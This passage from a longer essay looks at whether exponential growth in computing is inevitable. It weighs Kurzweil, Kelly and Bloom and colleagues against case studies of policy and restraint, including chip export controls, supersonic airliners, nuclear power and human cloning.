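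Over a longer timescale, one kind of hardware replaces another in a succession of S-curves. Kurzweil considers the usual objection that exponential growth ends when resources run out, as it does for rabbits that have overrun a new habitat. He answers that technology's resources are its own improving tools and human ingenuity, which are far less limited. But if people stopped working on it, the old technology would still level off and its successor would not be ready. Transistors could replace vacuum tubes around 1960 because laboratories had spent more than a decade improving them.

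### A target that the industry set itself

Many people in the chip industry think Moore's law continued because companies planned around it. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, quotes some of them in *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?*, a 2009 essay on his website, The Technium. Moore wrote in 1996 that the trend had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Carver Mead, the physicist and engineer who named Moore's law, said "it's not a law of physics, it's about human belief".

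A roadmap published in the 1990s by the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade body, helped drive the trend. It listed the performance each generation of chips would need and when. Making a chip takes lenses, chemicals and machinery from many suppliers, and none of them gains by being ready three years before the others. The roadmap let each supplier invest on the assumption that the rest would keep up. A company that fell behind the schedule expected to lose its customers.

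Companies also sped up the pace on purpose. Moore recalled that once the industry recognised it was introducing a new manufacturing process every three years, firms moved to every two years to get ahead of competitors.

Hard disks are an even clearer case. From 1956 to 1991, IBM improved the density of its disks by about 25 per cent a year. It owned the patents, and that rate kept its profits high. In the 1980s, smaller companies began selling disks that started out less dense but improved faster, and in 1990 IBM raised its target to 60 per cent a year. Over ten years, density grows ninefold at 25 per cent a year and 110-fold at 60 per cent. By the late 1990s, it was more than doubling each year. A dominant firm had thus held a major computing technology to a comfortable pace for more than three decades, until competition forced it to speed up.

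If the roadmap explanation is right, withdrawing effort could do more damage than the loss of money alone, because suppliers would also lose confidence in one another's plans. According to HughPickens.com, in *Fifty Years of Moore's Law*, the engineer Chris Mack argued that nothing about the trend was inevitable and credited hard work, ingenuity and market incentives. Tuomi disagrees with the roadmap explanation because he denies that Moore's law drove the industry at all. He argues that people kept redefining the law to suit the results. For example, Moore's 1965 version described the cheapest chip, while his 1975 version described the most complex one.

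### Kelly's case for inevitability

Kelly accepts that expectations steer investment but doubts that they can explain such a regular trend. He points out that DNA sequencing, magnetic storage and computing were all improving exponentially before anyone had noticed a law to follow. The trend in magnetic storage began in 1956, nine years before Moore's article. He also asks why belief has not halved the cost of solar panels or batteries every two years, which investors would have welcomed.

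Kelly's own explanation is physical. The trends he found all involve making things smaller or handling information. Shrinking a transistor makes it faster and cheaper and reduces its power use, whereas a larger aeroplane needs more energy. Computer processors and memory chips also improved at different rates, with processors doubling every 21 months and memory chips every 16, although the same industry made both. Kelly takes this difference as a sign that something in each technology sets its course.

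Later evidence has weakened the solar example. Farmer and Lafond found that the cost of solar modules had fallen by roughly 10 per cent a year since 1980, a steady exponential decline, though much slower than that of chips. Kelly also relies on Kurzweil's early data as proof that the trend began long before the roadmap, but Nordhaus's figures show little improvement in those years. Kelly's point about shrinking is stronger, because physics explains why effort spent on chips brought such large returns and the same effort spent on aircraft did not.

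Kelly concedes that "while Moore's Law is inevitable in its progression, its slope is not", and writes that money and laws can change the slope. One of his examples is the cost of sending data over long distances in the United States, which halved every 79 months until about 1993, then every 12 months after deregulation and the arrival of new fibre-optic equipment. The two changes happened together, so the figures can't show how much of the improvement came from deregulation.

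Kelly says that whether computing power doubles every month or every decade depends on a society's population, economy and finances. Over fifty years, doubling every two years multiplies computing power by about 33 million, while doubling every ten years multiplies it by 32. Both count as the same inevitable progression on Kelly's definition, but if both had started in 1965, the slower society would only now have the computing power that the faster one reached in about 1977. His argument is therefore a case for inevitability in the weaker sense that the technology will come eventually.

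Kelly also thinks that announcing the end of the trend would not stop it, because one determined company could carry on and restart the race. Even if communism had won the Cold War and every chip designer had worked under a Soviet-style government, he expects that chips would still have improved exponentially, only more slowly. Thousand Nations' *What Technology Wants* (2010), a blog reply to Kelly's book of the same name, disputes this on the grounds that Soviet planners and managers had strong reasons to avoid innovation. It adds that innovation may depend on having many countries, so that an idea blocked in one can move to another. A single world government would remove both that option and the rival company that Kelly expects to restart the race.

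### The rising price of each doubling

The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how much effort Moore's law required. They estimated research effort by dividing the research spending of chip companies and their suppliers by the wage of skilled workers. Research productivity is then

growth rate of transistors per chip / effective number of researchers.

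The growth rate stayed at about 35 per cent a year, or a doubling every two years. The effective number of researchers rose 18-fold between the early 1970s and 2014. Research productivity therefore fell by nearly 7 per cent a year, halving about every ten years.

Companies spent part of that money on goals other than density, such as lower power consumption, so the calculation may overstate the decline. But the increase in spending is too large for those goals to explain all of it. The line on the chart stayed straight partly because spending kept growing rapidly, which the chart does not show.

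Their figures allow a rough estimate of what would happen if research spending stopped growing, assuming that research productivity keeps falling by the same proportion with each doubling of transistors. The number of transistors would rise about 14-fold in ten years, instead of 32-fold, and about 80-fold in twenty years, instead of 1,000-fold. By then the doubling time would have lengthened from two years to nearly five. Halving research effort would double the doubling time immediately.

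The table sets out what each explanation implies.

| Explanation | What sustains the trend | Result if effort falls |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's simple feedback model | Better computers | No change, because effort is not in the model |
| Kurzweil's model with spending | Better computers and the money people spend on them | Growth slows in proportion and stops if spending stops |
| Succession of S-curves | A new kind of hardware in time to replace the old | The old hardware levels off and its successor arrives late |
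| Learning from production | Total output | Improvement slows with orders |
| Industry roadmap | Shared plans and fear of competitors | Growth slows, perhaps sharply, as firms lose confidence in the schedule |
| Kelly | The physics of small things, at a rate set by money and law | The same path at a slower pace |
| Bloom and colleagues | Research effort that keeps growing | Growth slows even if effort only stops rising |

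Only the simplest version of Kurzweil's model supports the inevitability argument, and Kurzweil himself added spending to the model. The explanations are also compatible with one another. Shrinking components could have offered unusually large returns that attracted growing research budgets, and firms could have coordinated that research through a roadmap.

### The end of faster clocks

For decades, smaller transistors brought faster processors almost automatically. A processor works in steps timed by a clock, so a faster clock means more steps per second. If engineers make every dimension of a transistor 1.4 times smaller and reduce its voltage by the same factor, each switch uses about 2.7 times less energy. They can then fit twice as many transistors in the same area and run the clock 1.4 times faster without the chip giving off more heat. Engineers call this relationship Dennard scaling,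 after Robert Dennard of IBM.

It broke down in the mid-2000s because engineers could no longer reduce the voltage much without current leaking through switched-off transistors. At a constant voltage, the same step in miniaturization doubles the heat from the chip, so manufacturers began raising clock speeds more slowly. Intel's fastest desktop processor ran at 3.8 billion cycles a second in 2004 and 6.2 billion in 2024. If the speed had doubled every two years, it would have reached almost 4,000 billion.

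Manufacturers put several processors, or cores, on each chip instead. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, measured the effect by extending Nordhaus's work with standard industry tests that run real programs. Some tests time a single task, and others measure how many tasks a machine completes in a given period. Coyle and Hampton fitted a spline, the same kind of jointed line Nordhaus used, and let its slope change in 2005 and 2015.

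Single-task performance improved more slowly after 2005. The number of tasks a computer could complete in a given time kept growing at about its earlier rate until around 2015, then its growth slowed too. Whether progress slowed in 2005 therefore depends on what the computer is used for. Extra cores do little for a program that must finish each step before starting the next, but they help a company handle thousands of separate requests.

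Coyle and Hampton found that the cost of computation has continued to fall rapidly, and that the decline began to slow only in the mid-2010s. Newer kinds of chip and cloud computing, in which customers rent machines over the internet, helped to keep costs falling. Their data have limits because the tests mostly cover servers, and the prices come partly from online listings and partly from figures uploaded by volunteers. They also chose the break points in the trend line themselves, so the 2015 date for the slowdown is approximate.

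Transistor density grew unevenly well before clock speeds stalled. Burg and Ausubel found that density in Fairchild and Intel chips rose in waves, with rapid miniaturization during only about two-thirds of the period they studied. They suggest that the pauses occurred because a company needs time to earn back the cost of one manufacturing process before it pays for the next. Chip area also doubled about every eight years, which helped hide the pauses because the number of transistors per chip grew faster than density. That number doubled every 14 months at first and every 25 months later.

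Their data end in 2013, shortly before Intel stopped publishing the figures they needed. In *The End of Moore's Law*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks considers the trend over after fifty years. Kurzweil had expected it to end, and in 2001 he predicted that it would do so by 2019. Chip makers now stack some memory in layers, a step towards the three-dimensional successor he proposed, but the machines that lead his 2024 chart still use silicon integrated circuits. Vacuum tubes led for less than twenty years and separate transistors for about ten, whereas integrated circuits have led for about sixty. The succession of technologies he described was quick until the 1960s but has not clearly continued since.

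### Kurzweil's forecast for 2023

Kurzweil's 2001 essay predicted that $1,000 would buy 20 million billion (2 × 10¹⁶) calculations per second, his estimate of the human brain's capacity, around 2023. Letters from Prometheus' *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025) compares this forecast with the data in Kurzweil's 2024 book and finds that the best machine of 2023 fell short by a factor of about 100.

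A hundredfold shortfall is six or seven doublings. At the sixteen-month doubling time in Kurzweil's 2024 book, the forecast would come true about nine years late.

His forecast of the level assumed simple operations of the kind neural networks use, which he thought would be at least a hundred times cheaper than ordinary ones. That assumption doesn't explain the forecast's error, because the recent leaders in his data include chips designed for this work. Comparing growth rates avoids much of the problem of deciding what counts as a calculation. His 2001 formula gives an improvement of about 220,000-fold between 2005 and 2023, while his 2024 book reports about 11,200-fold. The formula was too high by a factor of about 20 over eighteen years that included the 2008 financial crisis and a pandemic, but no world war or depression on the scale of the 1930s.

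The forecast still got a great deal right, because few people in 2001 expected anything like an 11,200-fold gain. Letters from Prometheus reports a similar pattern in his other predictions, which have been more accurate about what would happen than about when. In 2012, volunteers judged 42 per cent of his claims for 2009 to be true, but in 2020 they found that many of the failed ones had since come true.

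### Is growth still faster than exponential?

Some of Kurzweil's readers think that the acceleration continues and that recent studies have missed it. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023) argues that researchers who study only recent chips see a single paradigm maturing, and that maturing paradigms always slow. It adds that a simple exponential extrapolated from any ten-year period of the twentieth century would have underestimated later progress. From the longer record, it estimates that price-performance was doubling every 0.93 years in 2023 and might improve about a thousandfold by 2030 instead of tenfold.

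The evidence offered is a graphics card that performed about 21 trillion calculations per second for $270, or about 8 × 10¹³ per second per $1,000. Kurzweil's formula gives about 10¹⁶ for 2023, around a hundred times more, although the card is supposedly in line with the century-long curve. Even Kurzweil's formula gives only about a 260-fold improvement between 2023 and 2030, not a thousandfold one.

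A reader who had designed chips replied that the hundredfold gain up to 2003 took six years, the next took nine, and the one that ended with this graphics card took eleven. The doubling times were therefore about 0.9, 1.4 and 1.7 years. If growth were still faster than exponential, they would be getting shorter.

Other readers argued that a chip shortage was hiding the true trend. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, was reportedly earning margins of 80 to 90 per cent on some of them, so prices could fall sharply once supply caught up. But Nvidia's accounts limit how much this can explain. In the year to January 2024, it made an operating profit of $33 billion on revenue of $61 billion. If it had sold the same chips at no profit, a dollar would have bought about 2.2 times as much computing, a little over one doubling. AMD, the maker of the $270 card, earned only $0.4 billion on revenue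 of $23 billion, so it had almost no room to cut prices.

The price data do not yet support the claim that a new paradigm will restore the old acceleration, but they cannot rule it out.

### AI chips since 2023

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, studied graphics processors (GPUs) released between 2006 and 2021 in *Trends in GPU price-performance*. Calculations per second per dollar doubled every 2.46 years for all the GPUs and every 2.07 years for those that researchers used for machine learning.

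A newer series covers the AI chips that customers bought from the beginning of 2023 to the end of 2025. Epoch AI found that their performance per inflation-adjusted dollar rose by about 49 per cent a year, doubling every 1.7 years. That is a threefold gain over almost three years, whereas Kurzweil's 2001 formula gives a gain of more than eightfold.

| Measure | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
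| Kurzweil's 2001 formula | At 2023 | 0.9 years |
| Kurzweil's 2024 chart | 1939–2023 | 1.3 years |
| Hundredfold gains in *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth* | 1997–2003 | 0.9 years |
| | 2003–12 | 1.4 years |
| | 2012–23 | 1.7 years |
| Epoch AI, all GPUs | 2006–21 | 2.5 years |
| Epoch AI, machine-learning GPUs | 2006–21 | 2.1 years |
| Epoch AI, AI chips by spending | 2023–25 | 1.7 years |

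The drop from 2.1 to 1.7 years may be a real acceleration, but Epoch AI also changed its measure. The newer figure weights each chip by customer spending, so Nvidia's expensive chips dominate it, whereas Kurzweil plots only the price-performance leaders.

Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), which presents Epoch AI's data, compares peak speed with purchase price alone, so it excludes the costs of electricity, cooling and buildings. It also measures speed in calculations with 32-bit numbers, whereas developers now usually train AI systems with shorter numbers that chips handle faster. A buyer's gain could therefore be larger or smaller than the chart implies.

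### What shortages did to prices

Recent shortages test the claim that outside events don't affect the trend. During the pandemic, people working from home bought computers, factories closed or lost supplies, and cryptocurrency miners bought graphics cards in bulk. In 2021, many cards sold for two or three times their list price. At the GPU doubling time of 2.46 years, doubling the price cancels about two and a half years of progress, and tripling it cancels almost four.

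Prices returned to around list price by the middle of 2022, after demand from miners collapsed. Manufacturers had kept releasing faster chips throughout the shortage, so buyers regained most of what they had lost. In this respect the shortage resembled the temporary shock that Kurzweil describes for the general economy. But a chart of list prices at launch would show no interruption, because the increase went to retailers and resellers.

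The memory shortage of 2026 has a different cause. Memory makers moved production to the fast memory that AI chips need, which left less capacity for ordinary memory. The price of ordinary memory more than doubled between mid-2025 and early 2026. Memory prices fell by an average of 36 per cent a year in Farmer and Lafond's data, so a doubling cancels about a year and a half of that decline.

The effect on a whole computer is smaller, because memory is only part of its price. If memory accounts for a fifth of the cost and doubles in price, the machine costs a fifth more, which cancels about five months of progress at a 1.7-year doubling time. Kurzweil's measure counts only calculations per second, so a machine sold at the same price with half the memory would score the same. Epoch AI's series stops at the end of 2025, too early to show how much of the increase reached buyers of AI chips.

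In this case, demand for computing made it more expensive, at least for a time. Under Wright's law, the extra production should eventually lower costs. In the short run, however, the price of computing depends on how much other people want to buy. Jurvetson denied this link to the economy.

### The price of AI output

AI services have become cheaper much faster than the chips that run them have. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) collected current and past prices for running language models on standard tests and found that the price of reaching a given score fell about five- to tenfold a year for frontier models.

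If chips improve by a factor of about 1.5 a year and suppliers pass on the whole gain, the remaining factor of roughly three to seven in the fall of AI prices must come from elsewhere. Developers can train smaller models to match older, larger ones, write software that uses chips more efficiently, or accept lower profits. None of these improves hardware price-performance, so a fall in the price of AI output isn't evidence that Kurzweil's curve has kept its pace.

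The price of matching last year's performance falls steeply, but a customer who always wants the best model may pay more. Gundlach and colleagues point out that much of the recent progress on advanced tests required costlier models. Old and new models run on the same chips, whose cost per calculation fell by about a third over the year.

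## Have policy and refusal ever slowed a technology?

Kurzweil thinks regulation, like wars and recessions, does little to slow technology. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he writes that it has so far had "little measurable effect" on his trends, and he expects the economic forces behind progress to keep growing unless a worldwide totalitarian state takes over. He compares controversies such as the one over stem cells to stones in a stream that progress rushes around. In January 2020 he added that none of these debates had held up a technology for even a week.

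Stem-cell researchers found ways around the restrictions. Embryonic stem cells come from embryos a few days old and can turn into any tissue. In 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding to lines of these cells that already existed. Some of the work moved to other funders, and in 2004 California's voters approved $3 billion for it. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka's group in Japan made ordinary mouse cells behave like embryonic ones, and a year later two groups did the same with human cells. Much of the work then no longer needed embryos. But many American laboratories had to keep separate equipment for newer cell lines until President Obama lifted the limit in 2009. Kurzweil's "one week" is too strong, though he is right that the field as a whole kept moving.

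Kurzweil's historical evidence is that technology grew exponentially through a period of extensive regulation. *Regulation, Government, "The Singularity is Near"* (2005), a post on the longevity research website Fight Aging!, objects that the freedom to do research varies and that people have to fight for it.

The evidence is also weak because regulators had little to do with computing. Nobody needed a licence to sell a calculator or a faster processor domestically. Western governments restricted computer sales to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War, but they did not want to slow their own manufacturers, and their largest interventions promoted computing.

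### Governments that sped computing up

Jack Kilby at Texas Instruments and Robert Noyce at Fairchild invented the integrated circuit in 1958 and 1959, largely with their companies' own money. Early chips cost far more than the separate transistors they replaced, and few commercial customers wanted them. The US Air Force wanted them for the Minuteman II missile, and NASA for the Apollo spacecraft's guidance computer. Both needed small, light and reliable electronics more than cheap ones. The table gives the usual estimates for American chip production.

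| Year | Value of production | Average price per chip | Government's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | $50.00 | 100 per cent |
| 1963 | $16 million | $31.60 | 94 per cent |
| 1964 | $41 million | $18.50 | 85 per cent |
| 1965 | $79 million | $8.33 | 72 per cent |
| 1966 | $148 million | $5.05 | 53 per cent |
| 1967 | $228 million | $3.32 | 43 per cent |
| 1968 | $312 million | $2.33 | 37 per cent |

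Dividing value by price gives about 80,000 chips in 1962 and 134 million in 1968. Total output to date therefore doubled between eleven and twelve times, while the price halved between four and five times. The price fell by about 23 per cent with each doubling of total output. Because output rose over time, these figures cannot show how much of the price fall came from the orders.

The figures allow a rough guess at how far the government moved the trend forward. Manufacturers had made about 2.8 million chips by the end of 1964. Private customers alone did not buy that many until the end of 1965, and they did so at prices that government orders had helped to lower. Without those orders, the delay would probably have been longer, unless manufacturers had sold below cost to build a market, as Fairchild did in the mid-1960s. The purchases moved the trend forward by at least a year or so, but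 seven years of prices are too few to show whether they also changed its slope.

The American government also changed who could use existing inventions. In 1949 it sued AT&T, the telephone monopoly that owned Bell Laboratories, for shutting rivals out of the telephone equipment market. They settled in 1956 with a consent decree, an agreement that a court enforces. Bell had to license all its existing patents free of charge, including those unrelated to telephones. The decree also confined Bell largely to communications, so the company that had invented the transistor could not sell computers commercially.

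In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) used the number of later patents citing each Bell patent as a sign of how much others had built on it. They matched Bell's patents with similar ones that belonged to other owners and compared citations to the two groups before and after the decree, using difference-in-differences as Babina and colleagues did in their study of bank failures.

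In their 2017 working paper, Watzinger and colleagues estimated that follow-on invention rose by 17 per cent, mostly because of young and small companies. In the 2020 version, they describe the increase as lasting but find it only outside telecommunications. A likely reason is that Bell still bought its equipment from its own manufacturing arm, so a newcomer with a free telephone patent had nobody to sell to.

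The study is good evidence that a legal settlement can speed up invention across many fields. But it does not measure the price of computing, and Bell had been licensing the transistor for a fee since 1952, so the decree's effect on Kurzweil's curve is unknown.

### Chip factories as a point of control

In *Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay from about 2012 that he later updated, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen asked whether governments could delay software copies of human brains by regulating chip factories, since such copies would need enormous computing power. He did not claim to have shown that a delay would be desirable.

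He wrote that Moore's law had held for decades, but that nobody had seriously tried to slow it. American governments had subsidised the research to gain an advantage over the Soviet Union, and the countries that made chips had avoided major wars. If the trend had survived a nuclear war, or the kind of legal attack that music companies made on file-sharing, he would count that as evidence that it was robust.

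Chip factories are a good target because they are few and very expensive. A new one cost about $1.5 billion in 1998, $3 billion in 2007 and more than $9 billion in 2012. Twenty manufacturers could make chips of the 130-nanometre generation, but only five could make those of the later 22- and 20-nanometre generations. The industry has become more concentrated since then. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest patterns, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the most advanced chips.

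Gwern also thought secret factories were unlikely, because a plant can draw 60 megawatts of power, needs huge amounts of purified water and must keep out almost all dust. Building many small factories to escape regulation would raise costs and so slow progress. He concluded that a coalition of states could do lasting damage, but terrorists could not, because companies would guard their plants and rebuild.

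Gwern used the 2011 floods in Thailand to estimate how long the effects of losing factories last. The floods struck in October, at the centre of a region that handled a quarter of the world's hard-drive manufacturing. In March, before the floods, he had bought a 1.5-terabyte drive for $51. He assumed that prices halved every year, so about $50 should have bought 3 terabytes a year later. Instead, 3 terabytes cost $200, two halvings behind. The backup company Backblaze, which buys drives in bulk, did not get back to its September 2011 price per gigabyte until September 2013.

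The loss was about two years by both comparisons, and Gwern found no later catch-up. Progress also slowed afterwards. Backblaze's cost per gigabyte fell by 45 per cent in the two years to January 2011 but by only 26 per cent in the two years to January 2017, which lengthened the halving time from about 2.3 years to 4.6.

The flood explains the change in level well. It explains the change in slope less well, because mergers had left only three manufacturers and many customers were switching from desktop computers to tablets.

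Gwern doubted that governments would use the control he described. He thought China would probably reject any agreement to limit chips, and he was almost certain that no country would bomb factories to delay AI, since the United States had not attacked the Soviet nuclear programme even when it alone had the bomb. But he also noted that many people in 1945 thought the spread of nuclear weapons was inevitable, yet fewer than ten countries have them. He concluded that states can control the most advanced technology more easily than designs several decades old.

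### American controls on chips for China

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began using this point of control against China. It required licences, which it would normally refuse, for sales of the most capable AI chips there, and it restricted the equipment and expertise that Chinese firms needed to make such chips themselves. The Dutch government had kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019.

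Nvidia redesigned its products to stay inside the rules. The first version covered only chips that exceeded limits on both calculating speed and the speed of exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia therefore sold China the H800, which calculated about as fast as its leading H100 but exchanged data less than half as fast. The department closed that gap in October 2023. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, calculated about 15 per cent as fast as the H100.

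The H20 reportedly cost about half as much as the H100, so a Chinese buyer got less than a third as much computing per dollar. At the 1.7-year doubling time that Epoch AI found for recent AI chips, that set buyers back about three years. The loss was smaller for companies running finished AI models, because that work depends heavily on memory speed, and the H20's memory was at least as fast as the H100's.

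Buyers also found ways around the rules. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Other companies rented computers abroad. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 2,000 H800 chips, which it could buy legally before October 2023, to train a model that rivalled leading American ones at the end of 2024. But its founder said that the shortage of advanced chips worried him more than a shortage of money.

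The US government stopped H20 sales to China in April 2025, allowed them again that summer in return for a share of the revenue, and in January 2026 opened the way for sales of the H200, which is more than six times as fast. By then the Chinese government was pressing companies to buy domestic chips. Since late 2025, Nvidia has assumed no data-centre revenue from China in its sales forecasts. Chinese policy is therefore now part of the barrier, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of the American rules.

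The clearest effect is on manufacturing inside China. In 2019 SMIC, the country's leading chip maker, was about four years behind TSMC. In 2023 it was making 7-nanometre chips for a Huawei phone, five years after TSMC started making them. At the end of 2025 its best process still fell short of one TSMC introduced in 2020. An American official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia was selling millions.

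China was falling further behind the frontier. Some of that might have happened without the American rules, since each generation of chips is harder to make than the last and the Dutch restriction began three years earlier.

Export controls on chips to China did not slow the worldwide trend. In Epoch AI's figures, the price-performance of AI chips has improved since 2022 at least as fast as that of graphics processors did before then. Nvidia had more orders than it could fill, so chips that could not go to China went elsewhere. The controls changed how much computing China had and where computing was located.

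This is weak evidence that no policy could slow the trend, because the American government was trying to keep its own industry ahead. The export controls could even make a future worldwide limit harder to achieve. In 2024 China set up a state investment fund of about $47 billion for chips, and if its manufacturers succeed, the world will have a second supply chain that no American or Dutch decision can interrupt.

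### Airliners that stopped getting faster

The Douglas DC-3 of 1936 cruised at about 330 kilometres an hour and the Boeing 707 of 1958 at about 960, a doubling every fourteen years. If that rate had continued, airliners would now fly at about 26,000 kilometres an hour, nearly as fast as a satellite in low orbit, but a Boeing 787 cruises at about 900.

Frase (2011), in *The Perils of Extrapolation*, quotes the novelist Charles Stross, who pointed out that around 1950 people expected transport to keep getting faster and hardly thought about computers. The early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so they couldn't easily tell from speeds alone that the rise was nearly over.

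Physics accounts for much of the halt. Air resistance rises steeply near the speed of sound, about 1,060 kilometres an hour at cruising height. The drag on an aircraft in level flight is

drag = weight / (lift-to-drag ratio),

and the ratio was about 17 for a Boeing 747 but only about 7 for Concorde at twice the speed of sound. Each tonne of Concorde therefore needed about 2.4 times as much thrust. Its engines worked very efficiently at that speed, which recovered some of the loss, but it still burned roughly as much fuel across the Atlantic as a 747 carrying four times as many people. After oil prices rose in 1973, few airlines wanted such an aircraft.

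The US Congress ended funding for Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971, and in 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land because of the noise. The ban closed the biggest market and probably discouraged work on quieter designs. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the aviation regulator to lift the ban.

The Soviet Union provides a rough test of how much the American decisions mattered. It built its own supersonic airliner, the Tu-144, and had little reason to fear protests about noise, but the plane carried passengers for less than a year. Airlines put only fourteen Concordes into service, even though Concorde could fly freely over the Atlantic. Airliner speeds therefore almost stopped rising mainly because of physics and fuel costs, and regulation contributed less.

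Kurzweil could reply that his law covers only information technologies. But aviation also had a succession of paradigms, from propellers to jets, and the next one, the supersonic airliner, was flying by 1969. Customers did not want it at the price, and subsonic jets have now been the standard for more than sixty years.

### Nuclear power in different countries

Nuclear reactors are a better test of deliberate choice, because countries with access to the same physics and similar designs got very different results. AI Impacts studied them as part of its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which looks for cases where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because it would harm others.

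According to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, nuclear construction costs at first followed Wright's law, falling as total capacity grew. Around 1970, regulation and public opposition began to raise costs and reduce the number of plants built. With fewer plants, the industry learned less, so costs stayed high and utilities ordered even fewer.

Suppose each doubling of capacity cuts costs by 20 per cent. An industry that doubles its capacity five times cuts its costs to 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent of the starting figure, while one that stops after the first doubling stays at 80 per cent. A temporary refusal to build can therefore leave a lasting difference in costs, even if the rules add nothing to the cost of a plant.

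Safety oversight probably doesn't explain all of the tenfold rise in American nuclear construction costs that AI Impacts attributes to it. Growth in electricity demand slowed sharply after 1973, interest rates rose, and utilities had cancelled dozens of reactors before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. American companies also built many different designs, which limited what they could learn from one plant to the next.

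France had the same oil shocks and used an American type of reactor, but it ordered standard designs in large batches through one state-owned utility, and its costs rose much less. South Korea also repeated its designs, and its costs fell. Physical limits can't explain these differences, which come partly from how countries organised construction and partly from how much opposition they faced and how regulators responded.

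Other countries refused nuclear power outright. Italians voted against it in a 1987 referendum, and Germany decided in 2011 to close its remaining plants. *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, a table of such cases from AI Impacts, estimates that countries that held back lose $1 billion to $10 billion a year, along with thousands of lives, largely because coal plants pollute the air.

AI Impacts gives a reason regulators can resist gains of that size. They get the blame if they approve a plant and it goes wrong, but little credit if it runs safely, and nobody holds them responsible for a good plant they never approved.

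Its main doubt about the nuclear power case is that the people making the decisions may not have been giving up much themselves. Much of the benefit would have gone to the public as cleaner air, so no company or official could collect it. By contrast, companies that expect to sell a faster chip can collect most of the gain.

Even with that doubt, nuclear power is the strongest of these cases for a change in slope. American costs went from falling to rising, and policy was one of the main causes. Worldwide, deployment slowed and shifted towards Asia, where China has built most of the recent reactors.

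### Human cloning

Nobody is known to have cloned a baby. Scientists in Scotland produced Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult cell, in 1996 and announced her the next year. Governments rushed to ban human cloning, while several groups promised to clone a person. One was the Raëlians, a religious movement that later claimed to have produced 14 cloned babies but let nobody test them.

The law professor Henry Greely calls it a mystery that no one has made a real attempt to clone a person. Greely (2020), in *Human reproductive cloning*, points out that the bans are patchy and that many countries never passed one. In the early years, technical limits explained the lack of attempts. Shoukhrat Mitalipov's group in Oregon used more than 15,000 monkey eggs in its research, and it did not make cloned human embryos that survived long enough to yield stem cells until 2013. The group never tried to start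 a pregnancy with them.

In 2018 a Chinese group reported the first monkeys cloned by the method used to create Dolly the sheep. About 80 embryos led to six pregnancies and two live births. At that rate, one human birth would take about 40 embryos and two failed pregnancies, which few doctors or women would accept. The technique has since improved enough for companies to sell cloned dogs and livestock, but DW reports that primates are still the least likely of cloned mammals to be born and survive.

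Demand for human cloning is also weak. In Live Science's *Why haven't we cloned a human yet?*, Greely said he saw no good reason to make human clones. Medical researchers had wanted cloned embryos as a source of cells that a patient's body would not reject, but Yamanaka's method made such cells easier to get, without eggs or embryos. Anyone hoping to improve a child would now turn to gene editing, which can do more than copy an existing person.

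Kurzweil's image of a stream fits the medical work, which found another route, but not the cloning of a baby, which has not happened. Deliberate refusal played some part in this. He Jiankui, the Chinese scientist who edited the genes of babies born in 2018, went to prison for three years, and Greely thinks his sentence may have discouraged others. But refusal was easy to maintain because cloning a baby had poor odds of success and few customers. Level and slope mean little for a technology with no price and no series of products, so any effect of refusal is a delay of unknown length in a single event.

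### Which cases people collect

People tend to plot technologies that improved. *Review of Kurzweil The Singularity is Near*, a LessWrong forum discussion, includes the complaint that Kurzweil chose technologies that fit his law and left out many that didn't. A reader fairly objected that this complaint is common and means little without specific cases.

Kurzweil can exclude airliner speed and American reactor costs from his argument because they are not information technologies. Hard drives are, so he cannot exclude them, and their cost per gigabyte fell half as fast after the Thai floods as before. Farmer and Lafond's forecasting tests also left out the technologies that had not improved.

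People who study restraint select in the other direction, toward cases where it worked. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists valuable technologies that Grace thinks safety or ethical concerns have drastically slowed, including some vaccine research and gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a wild population. She did not set out to count failed attempts at restraint, such as the 1899 Hague agreement by European governments not to use shells that spread poison gas. By 1915 their armies were using gas on a large scale. AI Impacts also looks for cases where people resisted a temptation, so its collection cannot show how often people give in.

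Grace also cites a delay that involved no refusal. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria. Infections were killing hundreds of thousands of Americans a year, but nobody made a serious effort to turn the mould into a drug until 1939. She takes this as a sign that economic forces are weaker than people assume. It also means that a technology can go unused for a decade without any policy against it, so a delay is not by itself evidence of restraint.

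Refusal may only delay some technologies. In 1974, scientists proposed cooling the planet by spreading reflective particles in the upper atmosphere, but most climate researchers avoided the subject for three decades. A few dozen influential people had held back a field that might be worth trillions of dollars a year. According to AI Impacts, the taboo ended after one of them, a prominent scientist, wrote about the idea, and the number of papers rose more than twentyfold within two years. Opposition has still prevented most outdoor experiments, and no government has deployed the technique.

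## Does it follow that restraint is futile?

Restraint has slowed some technologies and not others, so anyone who calls it futile for AI has to explain why AI belongs in the second group. Several writers have tried since 1993. Most of them accept that computing grows exponentially, but they rely mainly on competition between firms and states. None argues that restraint must fail because the growth continued through the Depression.

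### Vinge's argument

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer at San Diego State University, argued before Kurzweil did that restraint is futile. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He based these dates largely on the "amazingly steady curve" of computer hardware.

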